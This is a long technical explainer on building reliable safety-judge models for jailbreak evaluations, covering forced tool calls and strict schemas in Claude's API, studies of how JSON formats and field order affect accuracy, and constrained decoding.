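A narrow definition should limit overuse. The prompt could reserve the label for cases where the judge declines the task or the response is missing, and state that it does not cover borderline or incoherent responses. The label's name also matters, because "unclear" may share its first token with "unsafe", which would bring back the earlier problem. The evaluator should count these cases as unread when calculating the bounds on the attack success rate. The evaluator could also rerun them with only "safe" and "unsafe" allowed,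 and have a person label a sample, to measure how accurate the judge's forced verdicts are.

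## Forced tool calls: strict tool use in the Claude API

Developers mostly use tool calls to let a model act. The developer describes some functions, the model replies with the name of one and its arguments, and the developer's program runs the function and sends back the result. An evaluator can stop at the model's reply. If the function is called `record_verdict` and one of its arguments is the label, the reply already contains the verdict. Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *Choosing a model* suggests using tools this way to get JSON, with a function called `record_summary` as its example.

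### One verdict as a function call

A request to Claude Opus 5 for the burglary item could look like this. The example omits the `messages` field, which contains the judge prompt, including the burglary request and the tested model's response.

```
{"model": "claude-opus-5",
 "max_tokens": 1024,
 "tools": [{
   "name": "record_verdict",
   "description": "Records the verdict on the response.",
   "strict": true,
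   "input_schema": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {
       "explanation": {"type": "string"},
       "label": {"type": "string", "enum": ["safe", "unsafe"]}},
     "required": ["explanation", "label"],
     "additionalProperties": false}}],
 "tool_choice": {"type": "tool", "name": "record_verdict"}}
```

The reply contains a block with the arguments:

```
{"type": "tool_use",
 "name": "record_verdict",
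 "input": {
   "explanation": "Warns that burglary is illegal but then lists tools and steps.",
   "label": "unsafe"}}
```

The program reads `label` from there, and no function called `record_verdict` has to exist.

The tool's description is also part of the judge prompt. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, and a detailed description is the most important factor in how well a tool works. A description that defines "unsafe" slightly differently from the main instructions could change verdicts, given how far small wording changes moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels in Zhang's experiment.

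Claude may also call a tool more than once in a reply, so a judge could return two verdicts on the same response. Combining a forced call with the `disable_parallel_tool_use` setting limits the reply to exactly one tool call.

### Forcing the call and enforcing the arguments

The request above sets both `tool_choice` and `strict`. `tool_choice` makes Claude call `record_verdict`, but doesn't check the arguments. `strict` makes the arguments fit the schema, but only if Claude calls the tool.

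Suppose that with neither setting, a judge answers in text instead of calling the tool 3% of the time, and 2% of its calls have a missing or disallowed label.

| Settings | What can still go wrong with the format | Readable verdicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No call, or a call with a bad label | 951 |
| Strict only | No call | 970 |
| Forced only | A call with a bad label | 980 |
| Both | Neither of these | 1,000 |

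An earlier 2026 version of Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends combining the two for exactly this reason. Refusals and truncation remain possible even with both.

Large models also make errors in the arguments. *Better Models*, a developer's blog post from July 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 added invented fields, such as "requireUnique" and "notes", when it called a file-editing tool without strict mode. In one user's session this happened about 20% of the time. The fields the tool needed were correct in the calls the developer inspected, and turning on strict mode eliminated the problem.

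A judge would probably make this mistake far less often. The developer could reproduce it only in long sessions in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem, not with a single fresh request. The tool's arguments were also nested more deeply than a verdict needs to be. An extra field does no harm if the program reads only `label`, but a program that rejects unknown fields loses a good verdict.

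A more serious concern is that forcing the call may hide refusals. The interface writes the beginning of the tool call, and Claude continues from there. Anthropic notes that Claude won't write any ordinary text first, even if the prompt asks for it. A judge that would have declined in ordinary text presumably has to fill in the arguments anyway, much like the open model whose apology the schema blocked. In the example, forcing the call recovers 30 verdicts per 1,000, but some of those might have been refusals that the evaluator would have wanted to see.

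### What strict mode does not enforce

Like OpenAI, Anthropic supports only part of JSON Schema. The same limits apply to strict tools and to JSON outputs, its feature for putting the whole reply in a fixed format. Neither can enforce a minimum or maximum value for a number, or the length of a text, and the API returns an error if a raw schema includes such a rule. Developers can again limit a score's range by listing the allowed values, as Anthropic does for the number of passengers in a flight-booking example.

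Some of Anthropic's software helpers for JSON outputs avoid the error by moving the unsupported rule into the field's text description. Some of these helpers also check the reply against the original rule. With the ones that check, a judge can still give a score of 7 on a five-point scale, but the evaluator gets a validation error instead of a verdict.

The length of the explanation is harder to control, because only the prompt can limit it. If a long explanation reaches the token limit, the reply may contain an incomplete tool call. *Choosing a model* recommends repeating the request with a higher limit.

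Capitalisation errors can still occur in strict mode, typically in the first letter of a word after a space. That makes "Not harmful" a riskier label than "safe".

The output's field order can also differ from the schema's, because the API puts required fields before optional ones. If the schema lists `explanation` before `label` but requires only `label`, the judge will give its verdict first, which slightly lowered accuracy in Biskupski and Kleber's study. Making both fields required keeps the explanation first.

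### From forced calls to JSON outputs

Until late 2025, forcing a tool call was a standard way to get a verdict from Claude in named fields, but the API did not enforce the schema. In November 2025 Anthropic released strict tool use and JSON outputs as a beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both features are now generally available. An evaluation script written for the beta may need changes, because the parameter for JSON outputs has moved from `output_format` to `output_config.format`, and using the old name causes an error unless the request includes the beta header.

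Anthropic has been withdrawing forced calls from its newest models. The earlier version of *Define tools* lists Claude Mythos Preview as rejecting them. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, also rejects them, although Claude Fable 5 accepted them. The current list has six models: Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 still accept forced calls.

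Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes two replacements for forced tool calls. The developer can leave the choice of tool to Claude, turn on strict mode and add an instruction to call the tool. Developers who forced a call only to get JSON in a fixed shape should use JSON outputs instead.

A safety judge usually belongs in the second group. With JSON outputs, the reply itself is the verdict, so the judge has no tool call to skip. The first option is closer to the "strict only" row of the table, with an added instruction that should make missing calls rarer. Its one advantage is that the evaluator can read the refusal when a judge declines in ordinary text.

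According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, customers who manage their own encryption keys cannot use strict tools or JSON outputs on either of these newest models. They have to ask for the call in the prompt and validate the arguments themselves, as in the "neither" row.

### A verdict without thinking

Many current models can "think" before they answer, which means generating a stretch of reasoning that the interface returns separately from the reply. No Claude model lets a judge think first and also forces it to call a tool. What happens instead depends on the model and the settings:

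| Model or setting | Result of forcing a tool call |
|---|---|
| The six newest models listed above | Error |
| Older models with a fixed thinking budget set by the developer | Error |
| Other models with adaptive thinking, where the model decides how much to think | Claude makes the call without thinking |

The last row is the most likely to mislead an evaluator. Claude Opus 5 thinks by default, but it doesn't think when a tool call is forced, and the request still succeeds. The only sign is that the reply contains no thinking block, so an evaluator might wrongly assume that the model reasoned about each response.

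It is unclear how much this matters for safety verdicts. *Define tools* says testing has shown that forcing a call "should not reduce performance", but gives no figures. The same statement appears in *Choosing a model* from 2025, so the testing may predate the models that think by default. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that thinking improves performance on complex tasks whose answers depend on intermediate work. Narrative, a company with its own interface for running models, rejects requests that combine thinking with a forced call. It says the answers are measurably worse, but doesn't publish the measurements.

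These claims could all be true. A judge needs little thinking to recognise a one-line refusal, and many responses in a safety test are no harder. If skipping thinking makes verdicts worse, it probably does so on long or ambiguous responses, where the judge has to work out whether scattered details together provide usable help. The explanation field gives a judge some room to reason before it chooses a label, though less than thinking would.

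An evaluator can measure the effect on Claude Opus 5, which allows thinking to be turned off at most effort levels, by collecting verdicts on the same human-labelled responses through a forced call, JSON outputs with thinking off, and JSON outputs with thinking on. The difference between the first two sets comes from the output channel, including the different system prompts that the interface adds for each, and the difference between the last two comes from thinking. These effects can't be separated on Claude Fable 5 because thinking is always on except during a forced call.

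Suppose JSON outputs and the forced call disagree on 20 of 200 responses, and the human labels match JSON outputs on 13 of them and the forced call on 7. JSON outputs would be three percentage points more accurate on this sample. But if neither setting were better, a split at least that uneven would happen about 26% of the time. The evaluator would need many more responses to be confident in a gap of that size.

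Some of the disagreements would also be ordinary variation between runs. Claude Opus 5 and the newer models reject any temperature other than the default, so an evaluator can't reduce this variation by using a temperature of 0. Running each setting twice would show how often a judge's verdict changes between identical runs, which is the baseline JudgeSense subtracts.

Upgrading a judge model can unintentionally change whether it thinks before giving a verdict. On Claude Fable 5, forced calls produced verdicts without thinking. Those calls fail on Claude Fable 5.1, and if the evaluator switches to JSON outputs, the judge can think first. Anthropic explained in the beta documentation that the grammar does not apply to thinking, so the judge can reason freely and still return JSON. If a tested model's attack success rate changes after the upgrade, the cause could be the new judge model, the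 new output channel or the thinking.

Thinking also counts toward the token limit. The migration guide for Claude Fable 5.2 warns that a request with a small limit can stop after the thinking and before any text. The 200 tokens that the stress test allowed GPT-4o mini could easily be too few for a model that thinks. Judges presumably think longest about the hardest responses, so a tight limit would tend to remove the verdicts on those responses.

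Turning thinking off also has drawbacks. *Thinking* warns that Claude Opus 5 can then occasionally write a tool call as plain text, so a program looking for a tool call would miss the verdict even though it is in the reply. With thinking off, Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs when the request also asks for JSON output. This resembles what Li and colleagues found in open models, and it could affect a judge that has to look something up before giving its verdict.

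### When another layer sits between the evaluator and Claude

Evaluators who compare judges from several companies often send every request in OpenAI's format and rely on a compatibility layer to translate it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* warns that the company's compatibility layer ignores the `strict` parameter for function calls, so the arguments may not fit the schema. An evaluator could set `strict` to true, see it in the saved request, and still get labels outside the allowed set.

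Other gateways, such as LiteLLM, translate the forced call. LiteLLM gives developers one interface to many providers, and it converts OpenAI's `tool_choice: "required"` into Anthropic's equivalent. The converted setting worked on Claude Fable 5 but returns an error on Claude Fable 5.1, so developers can at least see the failure, which they might not if the setting were ignored.

Evaluators can test whether `strict` reaches Claude by sending a schema with a rule that strict mode doesn't support, such as a minimum score. Anthropic's own interface should reject it. If the request succeeds, some layer has probably dropped either the setting or the rule. Evaluators can also check every label against the allowed values in their own code, which would catch an invalid label from any of these routes.

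## "Let Me Speak Freely?" and the dispute over JSON and accuracy

Whether forcing a tool call makes Claude's answers worse is part of a wider question about whether requiring a format changes a model's answers. Researchers have argued over this since August 2024, when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned much worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. A company with a commercial interest in the opposite view replied, and an independent developer reran the tests and got mixed results.

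No model in these experiments had to judge whether a response was harmful. The tasks were mostly mathematics, word puzzles and general classification, so the results can suggest how a format might affect a safety verdict, but not how much.

### The original experiment

Tam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. These models are long outdated, and the reasons for their scores matter more now than the scores. The main conditions were:

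| Condition | How the model answered |
|---|---|
| Free text | It reasoned and answered in ordinary language |
| Format instructions | The prompt asked for JSON, XML or YAML with a reasoning field and an answer field |
| JSON mode | The provider's or server's JSON setting was on |
| Conversion afterwards | It answered in free text, then rewrote that answer in the format |

The "JSON mode" label is loose. For OpenAI's models it meant function calling, so that condition was closer to a tool call.

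The three reasoning tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), tracking objects that people swap (Shuffled Objects), and joining the last letters of four names (Last Letter). In Last Letter, "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". In the four classification tasks, models chose one of 49 diagnoses for a patient (DDXPlus), sorted financial text by topic (MultiFin), decided whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and named the type of stereotype in a passage.

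The format tax is accuracy with free-form answers minus accuracy when a format is required. It is positive when the format does harm. These are some of the largest changes in both directions, in per cent correct, with JSON as the format:

| Task | Model | Free text | Format instructions | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
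| School mathematics | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| School mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Diagnosis | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Diagnosis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Sport plausibility | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Financial topic | Llama 3 8B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 54.8 |

"Let Me Speak Freely?" found that JSON mode lowered Gemini's accuracy by about 65 points on the Last Letter task but raised it by 43 points on diagnosis. Most models lost almost no accuracy when they answered in free text first and converted the answer to JSON afterwards, since they had already done the reasoning.

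Each score is an average over up to nine prompt wordings, and results vary a lot between them. GPT-3.5's 25.2% on Last Letter has a standard deviation of 29 points, so some wordings must have worked far better than others.

Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause of the accuracy losses, because Gemini and GPT-3.5 made almost none. This argument doesn't hold for Claude 3 Haiku, whose mathematics score fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% with JSON instructions. About 60% of those JSON replies couldn't be parsed. If they were marked wrong, and Haiku would otherwise have been as accurate on them as in free text, they explain about 52 of the 63 lost points. When the prompt asked for JSON without prescribing the fields, the score was 87.0%.

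### Which results matter for a safety label

A safety judge reads a text and picks a label from a short list, so its task is much closer to the classification tasks than to arithmetic. JSON mode beat free text in nine of the twelve classification comparisons, and the median change was about four points in favour of JSON mode.

To solve school mathematics problems, a model must work out intermediate results that the question doesn't give. A judge probably doesn't need to do this unless the response is long or ambiguous, or the criteria have several parts that must all be met. The findings on mathematics are a reason to test a judge on those cases separately.

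Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode improved classification accuracy by keeping models to the permitted answers. Some of their classification prompts forbid the reply "Insufficient information", which suggests that models had been avoiding a choice. Part of the gain may therefore come from models committing to an answer rather than diagnosing better. If a safety judge improved in the same way, part of its gain could come from forced verdicts on responses it would otherwise have refused to assess.

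### The reply from .txt

The company .txt develops Outlines, one of the two constrained decoding tools that Chavan tested, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Its reply, *Say What You Mean* (2024), by Will Kurt, points out that the original paper found gains on classification and disputes its reasoning results.

Kurt's most convincing objection is that the conditions used different prompts. The free-text prompt described the expected answer. In one JSON-mode condition for Llama 3 8B, the prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. A low score in that condition is weak evidence about JSON, because the prompt gave the model no indication of what to write.

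The second objection concerns parsing. Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku extract the final answers and called this a "perfect text parser". Kurt reread one saved set of Llama's free-text answers to Last Letter. The answers scored 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku, and 61% with a set of patterns that Kurt extended by hand. Many of the answers the strict pattern missed were reasonable, such as "e-S-S-E" for "ESSE".

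The choice of parser can determine whether the format tax is positive. In the original paper's data, GPT-3.5's free-text mathematics answers scored 43.7% when parsed with a strict pattern and 75.5% when parsed with the second model. Its JSON answers averaged 49.3%. JSON therefore appears to improve accuracy by about six points under the strict pattern and to reduce it by about 26 under the second model. The prompts were not identical, but the gap between the parsers is much larger than most of the effects in this dispute.

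Kurt also objects to treating JSON mode as constrained decoding. He reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and accuracy was slightly higher on all three when the output structure was enforced.

The reply's conclusion, "Structured generation improves performance", is too strong for this evidence. Last Letter has 150 questions, so the rise from 73.3% to 77.3% is a net gain of six answers. The rerun is good evidence that the original losses were avoidable, but weak evidence that structured generation improves accuracy.

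### Castillo's reruns

Dylan Castillo, a developer who uses structured outputs, found the reply compelling but wondered whether it would hold for other models. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), he first repeated the Llama tests and noticed that Kurt's prompts for the "unstructured" condition had also asked for JSON in two of the three tasks. Those comparisons tested the effect of the constraint but not the effect of asking for a format, a distinction that two studies examined directly in 2026. Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the unstructured answers were ordinary text.

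| Llama 3 8B, per cent correct | Kurt, no constraint | Kurt, constraint | Castillo, free text | Castillo, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 79.5 |
| Last Letter | 73.3 | 77.3 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled Objects | 40.7 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 43.9 |

The result held for Llama, but other models behaved differently. Castillo tested GPT-4o mini, and then Gemini 1.5 Flash in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024). On mathematics and Last Letter, an enforced schema changed either model's accuracy by less than 1.5 points. On Shuffled Objects it did much more damage:

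| Shuffled Objects, per cent correct | Free text | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no examples in the prompt | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, three examples | 92.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no examples | 97.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, three examples | 92.7 | 85.0 |

JSON alone can't explain the loss of accuracy. When Castillo put the schema in Gemini's prompt instead of its settings and added three examples, the model scored 98.4%, the best result of any method on that task. Adding three examples to GPT-4o mini's enforced-schema prompt lowered its score by 24 points. The effect seems to depend on the combination of model, task and prompt, so a single figure for the format tax is rather meaningless.

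Castillo left out the classification tasks because he already believed structured outputs did better on them. As a result, the part of the original study closest to safety judging got the least scrutiny from either side.

### Why the order of the fields matters

The worst scores in the original experiment came from replies that gave the answer before the reasoning. Tam and colleagues found this order in every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 on Last Letter. Nearly all current language models write from left to right, and each token can depend only on earlier ones, so a label can't use an explanation that comes after it.

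A safety schema can have either order:

```
Explanation first
  "properties": {"explanation": {"type": "string"},
                 "label": {"type": "string", "enum": ["safe", "unsafe"]}}

Label first
  "properties": {"label": {"type": "string", "enum": ["safe", "unsafe"]},
                 "explanation": {"type": "string"}}
```

For the burglary response, which opens with a warning and then lists tools and steps, the two orders might produce:

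```
{"explanation": "Warns that burglary is illegal but then lists tools and steps.",
 "label": "unsafe"}

{"label": "safe",
 "explanation": "Tells the user that burglary is a crime."}
```

Write x for everything in the judge prompt and e for an explanation. The chance of an "unsafe" label is:

label first: p(unsafe | x)

explanation first: Σ p(e | x) × p(unsafe | x, e), summed over the possible explanations

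Suppose the judge has a 45% chance of answering "unsafe" if it must give the label at once, because the opening warning makes the response look responsible. If it explains first, it mentions the tools 80% of the time and only the warning 20% of the time. It answers "unsafe" 95% of the time after mentioning the tools and 10% of the time after mentioning only the warning. Explaining first therefore helps a great deal, raising the chance of an "unsafe" verdict from 45% to 78% (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10).

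A weaker judge might mention the tools only 30% of the time. Its total is then 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10, or about 36%, below the 45% it would get without explaining. Explaining helps only if the judge is likely to write a good explanation.

The order also affects how useful the explanation is to a person checking the verdicts, because an explanation written after the label may only justify it. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave a fact-checking model the wrong verdict and had it fill in the justification. In 56% of cases the justification supported the wrong verdict, sometimes with invented facts. This was a diffusion model, which can fill in text in any order, but there is little reason to expect left-to-right models to avoid the problem.

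### Experiments on field order

Reasoning before answering helps most clearly on difficult puzzles. In *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse* (2024), Castillo gave GPT-4o reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark. It got 46.7% right when it reasoned first and 33.3% when it answered first. The sample was small, and each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, but a paired comparison on the same questions indicates that the difference is probably not due to chance.

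*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) offers a similar account of losses on mathematics. According to the paper, accuracy falls when a model has to start writing structured output before it has finished reasoning, and recovers when the model reasons freely first. Models with spare capacity lose no accuracy.

The differences are much smaller on classification. Biskupski and Kleber's judges did slightly worse on average with the verdict first. In Devasier's fact-checking test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first. Qwen3-8B, which could generate reasoning before its JSON, scored higher with the verdict first (89.5%) than with the justification first (88.0%).

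*Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, an undated blog post, tested four GPT models on identifying the style of paintings. Putting the reasoning before the answer changed accuracy by less than two points for every model; two improved and two got worse. A harder version also required the model to use the style's number to pick a string of the right length. There, putting the reasoning first raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 3.9% to 10.2% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 7.8% to 6.5%. These scores are too low to show much about either order.

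*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to safety judging. It had two judges decide whether medical and scientific answers met specific criteria, and compared an explanation followed by a verdict, a verdict followed by an explanation, and a verdict alone. The judges were most accurate when they gave the verdict first and then explained it in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, explanations written after the verdict supported it more often than explanations written before it, although an explanation written to fit a verdict would be expected to agree with it.

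One reason for caution is that the reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people. The judges, Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS 20B, were also fairly small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bad explanation can mislead a weak judge, as in the 36% example above. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from how well other models learned from the smaller judge's verdicts.

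The order also changed which mistakes the judges made. When the verdict came first, they gave more verdicts in the tested model's favour. They correctly credited it with more of the criteria it had met, but also wrongly credited it with more that it had not. A safety judge with the same tendency would answer "safe" more often, though the judges might instead have been favouring whichever label means "yes".

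A shift like this can move the attack success rate without changing accuracy. Take 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful:

| Order | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses labelled unsafe | Accuracy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | 160 | 40 | 92% | 20% |
| Label first | 140 | 20 | 92% | 16% |

An evaluator who chose the order by accuracy alone would miss the difference between these two judges. Comparing false positives and false negatives separately would reveal it.

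Leaving out the explanation saves tokens, and it gave Zhang and colleagues the most repeatable verdicts when they ran the same prompt five times. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent without explanations. Its definition of consistency was stricter and included whether the answer a judge scored higher was also the one it preferred in a direct comparison, so a judge could repeat its verdicts and still count as inconsistent.

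### When the interface chooses the order

A schema that puts reasoning before the answer does not always produce replies in that order. While testing Gemini 1.5 Flash, Castillo saw double-digit losses in accuracy and traced them to the order of the fields. He generated 100 random schemas, and every reply listed its fields alphabetically, so "answer" came before "reasoning". Renaming "answer" to "solution" put the reasoning first and removed most of the loss.

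A developer's forum question, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, quotes Google's guide as saying that its API sorted properties alphabetically by default, while OpenAI's kept the schema's order. In another thread, *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer suggested adding prefixes such as "a_" and "b_" to the property names. Alphabetical sorting puts "label" before "reasoning", so a judge using those two fields would have given its verdict first. If the reasoning field had been called "explanation", it would still have come before the label.

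Gemini no longer does this for ordinary structured outputs. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (November 2025) announced that the API keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models, including through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Function calls may be an exception. In *Gemini Function Calling does not respect response schema field ordering*, a bug report on version 1.55.0 of Google's Python library, raghav-malik-bst defined the fields alpha, beta and gamma and got back beta, gamma and alpha. Google may have fixed this since, but an evaluator can easily check the order in the raw replies. Castillo's GPT-4o script rejected any reply with its fields in the wrong order.

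A schema can make the judge commit to a label too early even when the explanation field comes before the label field. Google's announcement includes a moderation example with two possible objects, one for spam that begins with a "reason" field and one for other content that begins with a "summary" field. The model classifies the content when it writes the first field name, before it gives any reason. A safety schema with separate objects for safe and unsafe responses would have the same problem. Using one object for both, with a shared explanation field before the label, avoids it.

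### Where to put the label definitions

A judge also needs a definition of "unsafe", which the evaluator can put in the prompt or in a schema field's description. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested both places in August 2026 with six GPT and Claude models in ten configurations.

The models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The four labels were invented words, including "tomil" and "varek", so a model could learn their meaning only from the definitions. Lin then moved the same definitions between the system prompt, the user prompt and the schema.

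Most configurations scored about the same whether the definitions were in the system prompt or the schema. But GPT-4.1 scored 89.6% with them in the system prompt and 77.1% with them in the schema, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 91.3% and 80.0%. Each gap is five or six of the 48 messages.

Contradictory definitions had larger effects. Lin put the right definitions in the system prompt and swapped them around in the schema:

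| Model | Right definitions only | Wrong definitions added in the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 91.3% | 93.8% |

Guessing would give 25%, so Claude Haiku 4.5 must have been following the schema much of the time. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score with the definitions in either place. A test without contradictions would not have revealed the problem.

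Swapping every definition is an extreme case. A more likely mistake in a safety evaluation is to update one copy of the definitions but not the other. The prompt might define a response as unsafe only if it gives usable help, while an old schema description still defines any discussion of a crime as unsafe. Placement probably matters less for familiar labels such as "safe" than it did for invented words, but a judge that misses the definition can apply its own default meaning instead, and the output won't show it. Lin recommends keeping a single copy of the definitions, by default in the system prompt.

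Adding a reasoning field before the label helped more than moving the definitions. With the definitions in the schema, the field raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in all five configurations that had room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 81.7% to 99.2% even with its own reasoning switched on. Lin did not test the same field after the label, so the results don't show how much the order matters. They suggest that a judge applying an unfamiliar definition benefits from writing out how the definition fits the case.

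## Whether the prompt or the decoder costs accuracy: two studies of 2026

An evaluator who enforces a schema usually asks for JSON in the prompt and also masks any token that would break the schema during decoding. Most of the 2024 experiments compared free text with both changes together, so they couldn't show which one lowered accuracy. If the mask is the cause, the evaluator could still ask for JSON, leave the output unconstrained and parse it afterwards. But removing the mask would recover very little accuracy if the prompt is the cause, and some verdicts might no longer parse.

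Two studies from 2026 separated the effects of the prompt and the decoder, and both attribute most of the loss of accuracy to the prompt. The study behind draft-conditioned decoding, the draft-first method described earlier, attributes the loss to the decoder's mask. Because the studies mostly used mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, they help explain how a format can lower accuracy but don't show how much it would affect a safety verdict.

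### Switching the mask on and off

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For each format, the prompt showed the grammar, some worked examples, or both.

The main comparison covers six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each prompt ran with the mask off and again with it on, so the wording was the same and only the decoder differed. This splits the format tax into two parts:

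format tax = (free-form − format requested) + (format requested − format requested and enforced)

Averaged over the three tasks and four formats, the open models scored 61.5% with free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the mask also enforced it. Requesting the format therefore lowered the average score by 4.2 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered the score by another 1.6.

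These scores include correct answers even when their format is invalid. This is a sensible way to test whether a model reasons worse, but it leaves out the mask's main benefit, which was to raise the share of validly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

The method of reading answers also affected the measured loss in this study. Lee and colleagues first scored the math answers with a fixed parser, which missed many correct answers inside formatted text. When they had GPT-5.4 nano compare the answers instead, the average loss on math fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so the parser had caused about a third of the apparent loss.

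### How often accuracy fell, and by how much

Six models, three tasks, four formats and two mask settings give 144 combinations. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of them and rose significantly in 4. Of the 72 losses, 40 were in mathematics, 26 in logic puzzles and 6 in science. The science test has 198 questions, compared with 500 for each of the others, so a loss of the same size is less likely to be significant there.

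To find the source, Lee and colleagues compared the prompt alone with the prompt plus the mask in 72 combinations of model, task and format. They found a significant effect in 39, and in 36 of those it appeared with the prompt alone. The mask contributed to the effect in 15 and was the only cause in 3 of them.

The table shows the size of the losses, which these counts leave out. It averages the six open models' published results for JSON, the format a safety judge is most likely to use.

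| Task | Free-form accuracy | Points lost when the prompt asks for JSON | Points lost when the mask also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.6% | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Science | 44.4% | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 58.6% | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The decoding mask had little effect on accuracy in science, but in mathematics it added more than four points to the loss. For the smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, it nearly doubled the mathematics loss, from 11.9 points to 22.8. The prompt causes more of the loss on average, but I would not call the mask harmless for a small model on a hard task.

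Asking for a format may lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-form ones. Few right answers became wrong when the length barely changed, but more than 40% did when the output became much shorter or much longer. The pattern was the same with and without the mask. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because the models generated one answer per question at a temperature of 1, and the study didn't repeat the free-form condition to measure how many.

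### Newer closed models

When the prompt asked for a format, three of the four closed models gained accuracy on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, and 8.0 with the mask. Claude and Grok supported the mask only for JSON, and neither lost accuracy with it.

Four models are too few to support a general rule, and Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the newer ones lose less accuracy to format requirements because of special training or greater ability. Hosted models have improved a lot since then, so a current one probably loses little accuracy with a simple schema.

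This resistance can be limited to one format. GPT-5.4 nano did well with a JSON mask, but an XML mask cut its mathematics score from 88.9% to 29.5%. Its output shrank to less than half its usual length, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. The newer model probably did worse with XML because OpenAI trained its structured output on JSON and the training didn't carry over to other grammars.

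A safety judge with an XML mask could fail in the same way. If the grammar allows only two labels, the judge can't put a placeholder in the label field. But it could write one in the explanation and then pick a label without assessing the response, and the output would still pass a format check.

### Why a mask cannot hurt a permitted answer

In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove that a mask cannot make the right answer less likely if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask.

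The proof uses the formula from Reddy and colleagues, in which the mask divides an answer's original probability by the product of the feasible masses, α₁ × α₂ and so on. No α can be greater than 1, so neither can their product, and dividing by it leaves the probability unchanged or raises it.

For example, suppose the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", which the model's tokenizer splits into "harm" plus "ful" or "less", and the right label is "harmful".

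| Step | Judge's own probabilities | Feasible mass |
|---|---|---|
| First token | "harm" 0.70, all others 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Second token, after "harm" | "ful" 0.60, "less" 0.30, all others 0.10 | 0.90 |

The mask raises the probability that the judge outputs "harmful" from 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 to 0.42 / (0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.67.

At a temperature of 0, the judge always outputs its most probable token. If it would have written the right answer in the allowed form without the mask, the mask doesn't block any of that answer's tokens, so the judge writes the same answer.

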